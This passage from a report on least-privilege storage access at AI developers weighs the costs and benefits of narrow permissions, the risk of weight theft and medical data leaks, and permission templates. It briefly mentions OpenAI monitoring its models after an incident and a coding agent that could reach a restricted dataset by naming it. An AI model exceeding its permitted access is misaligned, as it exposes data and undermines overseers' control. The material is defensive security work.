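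None of the three specifies how finely permissions must be divided, such as by checkpoint or between reading and deleting. The EU Code comes closest by specifically addressing people and software, but a developer could follow that measure and still let an authorised training job overwrite every checkpoint.

The American medical privacy rules known as HIPAA are more specific about who needs access. A hospital must identify which employees or classes of employees need patient information, and which categories each needs. If the hospital group that owns D2, the medical dataset, is American, its contract with the laboratory may have to impose some of these limits on the laboratory. The laboratory could then face more detailed legal rules about who may read D2 than about who may read W, even though W is the more valuable file.

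### What narrower permissions cost

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much AI research slows when storage permissions are narrower. Computers take negligible time to check a permission, about five microseconds a decision in the Cedar test, so the burden is mostly people's time and idle processors.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of the cost and delay involved in tightening security quickly. After the July incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, many workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move to new environments, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".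 It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Narrower permissions account for an unknown part of that, because OpenAI was also isolating networks and programs, expanding its monitoring and demanding stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. It gives a figure only for monitoring, which uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. That figure doesn't measure the overhead of least privilege. The delays may reflect the difficulty of changing a running system more than the difficulty of building it with narrow permissions from the start.

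If 200 researchers at a hypothetical developer each lose an hour a week requesting permissions and waiting for answers, the developer loses 200 hours a week, or the work of five full-time researchers. Somebody also has to read and answer the requests, and if the support team works only office hours, some researchers will wait until Monday.

Jobs that fail overnight can be expensive too. Suppose a job on 4,096 processors finishes a stage at 1 a.m. but cannot save its results because its access policy is missing a line for the new output folder. If the processors sit idle until someone arrives at 9 a.m., the developer loses 32,768 processor-hours, or about $65,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Most jobs are much smaller, and a good scheduler would reassign the processors to another user.

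Complicated rules also contain more mistakes. If each of the 52 permissions in the laboratory's finer table has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateur attackers could exploit misconfigurations. However, a mistake in one narrow rule will often expose only a single object or operation, while an unrestricted credential exposes everything even when nobody has made a mistake.

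### The case for broad internal access

Researchers cannot list in advance everything they will need to read. A researcher who notices a strange result may want to compare it with a failed run from last year, another team's dataset and six old checkpoints, all within an hour. If each comparison requires a form, she may not make any of them, and no log will record any discovery she missed. Safety research may suffer most because it often involves looking inside models in ways nobody planned.

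Supporters of broad access can add that employees are already trusted, and that no storage rule can remove the valuable techniques a senior researcher knows. Strict rules may lead people to keep private copies or share credentials. They also take up working hours every week to prevent a theft of weights that may never happen.

Suppose that the five lost researchers and their computing would have cost $10 million a year, and that a stolen model cost $300 million to develop. Considering only those two amounts, narrower permissions are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 3.3 percentage points (10 ÷ 300). A company that thinks its yearly chance of theft is only 1% would keep broad access, because narrower permissions could reduce that chance by at most one percentage point.

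That calculation leaves out deleted checkpoints, altered weights and the harm to patients whose records leak. It also leaves out harm to the public from a stolen model, which the developer may never have to pay for. Keeping broad access could therefore make commercial sense for a company and still impose a large risk on everyone else.

The case for giving researchers broad access is mainly about reading, because few surprising discoveries depend on permission to delete another team's checkpoints or overwrite the release weights. A developer could let researchers read almost all its web text and old experiments while giving write access only to the few programs that need it.

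#### Strict rules only where they matter most

RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that its developer has already made public. Small experimental models may also need little protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. At the example laboratory, letting everyone read D1, the web text, would remove many access requests and reveal little.

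This compromise works less well for researchers who need the newest and most valuable models. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. But for work that requires unrestricted access, RAND's remaining option is the isolated room, which it admits is expensive and hard to scale.

#### Permissions generated from the job description

Ana already writes a file for the scheduler that lists the code to run, the datasets to load and where to save the results. A program can generate the job's permissions from that file, so she does not have to describe the job twice. If the file names version 7 of D1 and the output folder `run-18/`, the job receives permission to read that version and create files in that folder. The permissions end when the job does.

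The program must also compare the request with what the project is allowed to use. Otherwise Ana, or the coding agent that edits her files, could get access to D2 by naming it. If the hospital group's licence doesn't cover the project, the scheduler should refuse the job when Ana submits it.

Checking permissions when a job is submitted would also prevent many overnight failures. The scheduler can check every read and write in the job description before it assigns any processors, so the missing folder causes an error at 6 p.m., while Ana is still at her desk. It can't check in advance any file names that the program generates during the run, so the job should have a general output folder where it may always create new files.

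#### Defaults that somebody has tested

Most training jobs need similar permissions, so the laboratory can write one template and reuse it. The finer table has 528 possible permissions, and the rules should allow 52 and refuse 476. A program could test all of them after every rule change. At five microseconds each, the decisions would take less than three milliseconds.

Refusals need testing as much as permissions do, because nobody complains about access that is too broad. These tests detect only departures from the table, so somebody still has to review the table when the work changes.

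No published figures show how much time templates or generated permissions save at an AI developer, or how many mistakes they prevent. A developer could collect such figures fairly easily. The store already records every refusal, and a support team could add whether the request was legitimate and how long the researcher waited. If the developer introduced the new permissions to one team a few months before another, it could also compare the two teams' failed jobs and idle processor-hours. These records would not count the experiments that researchers never tried, but the developer could ask researchers about those.
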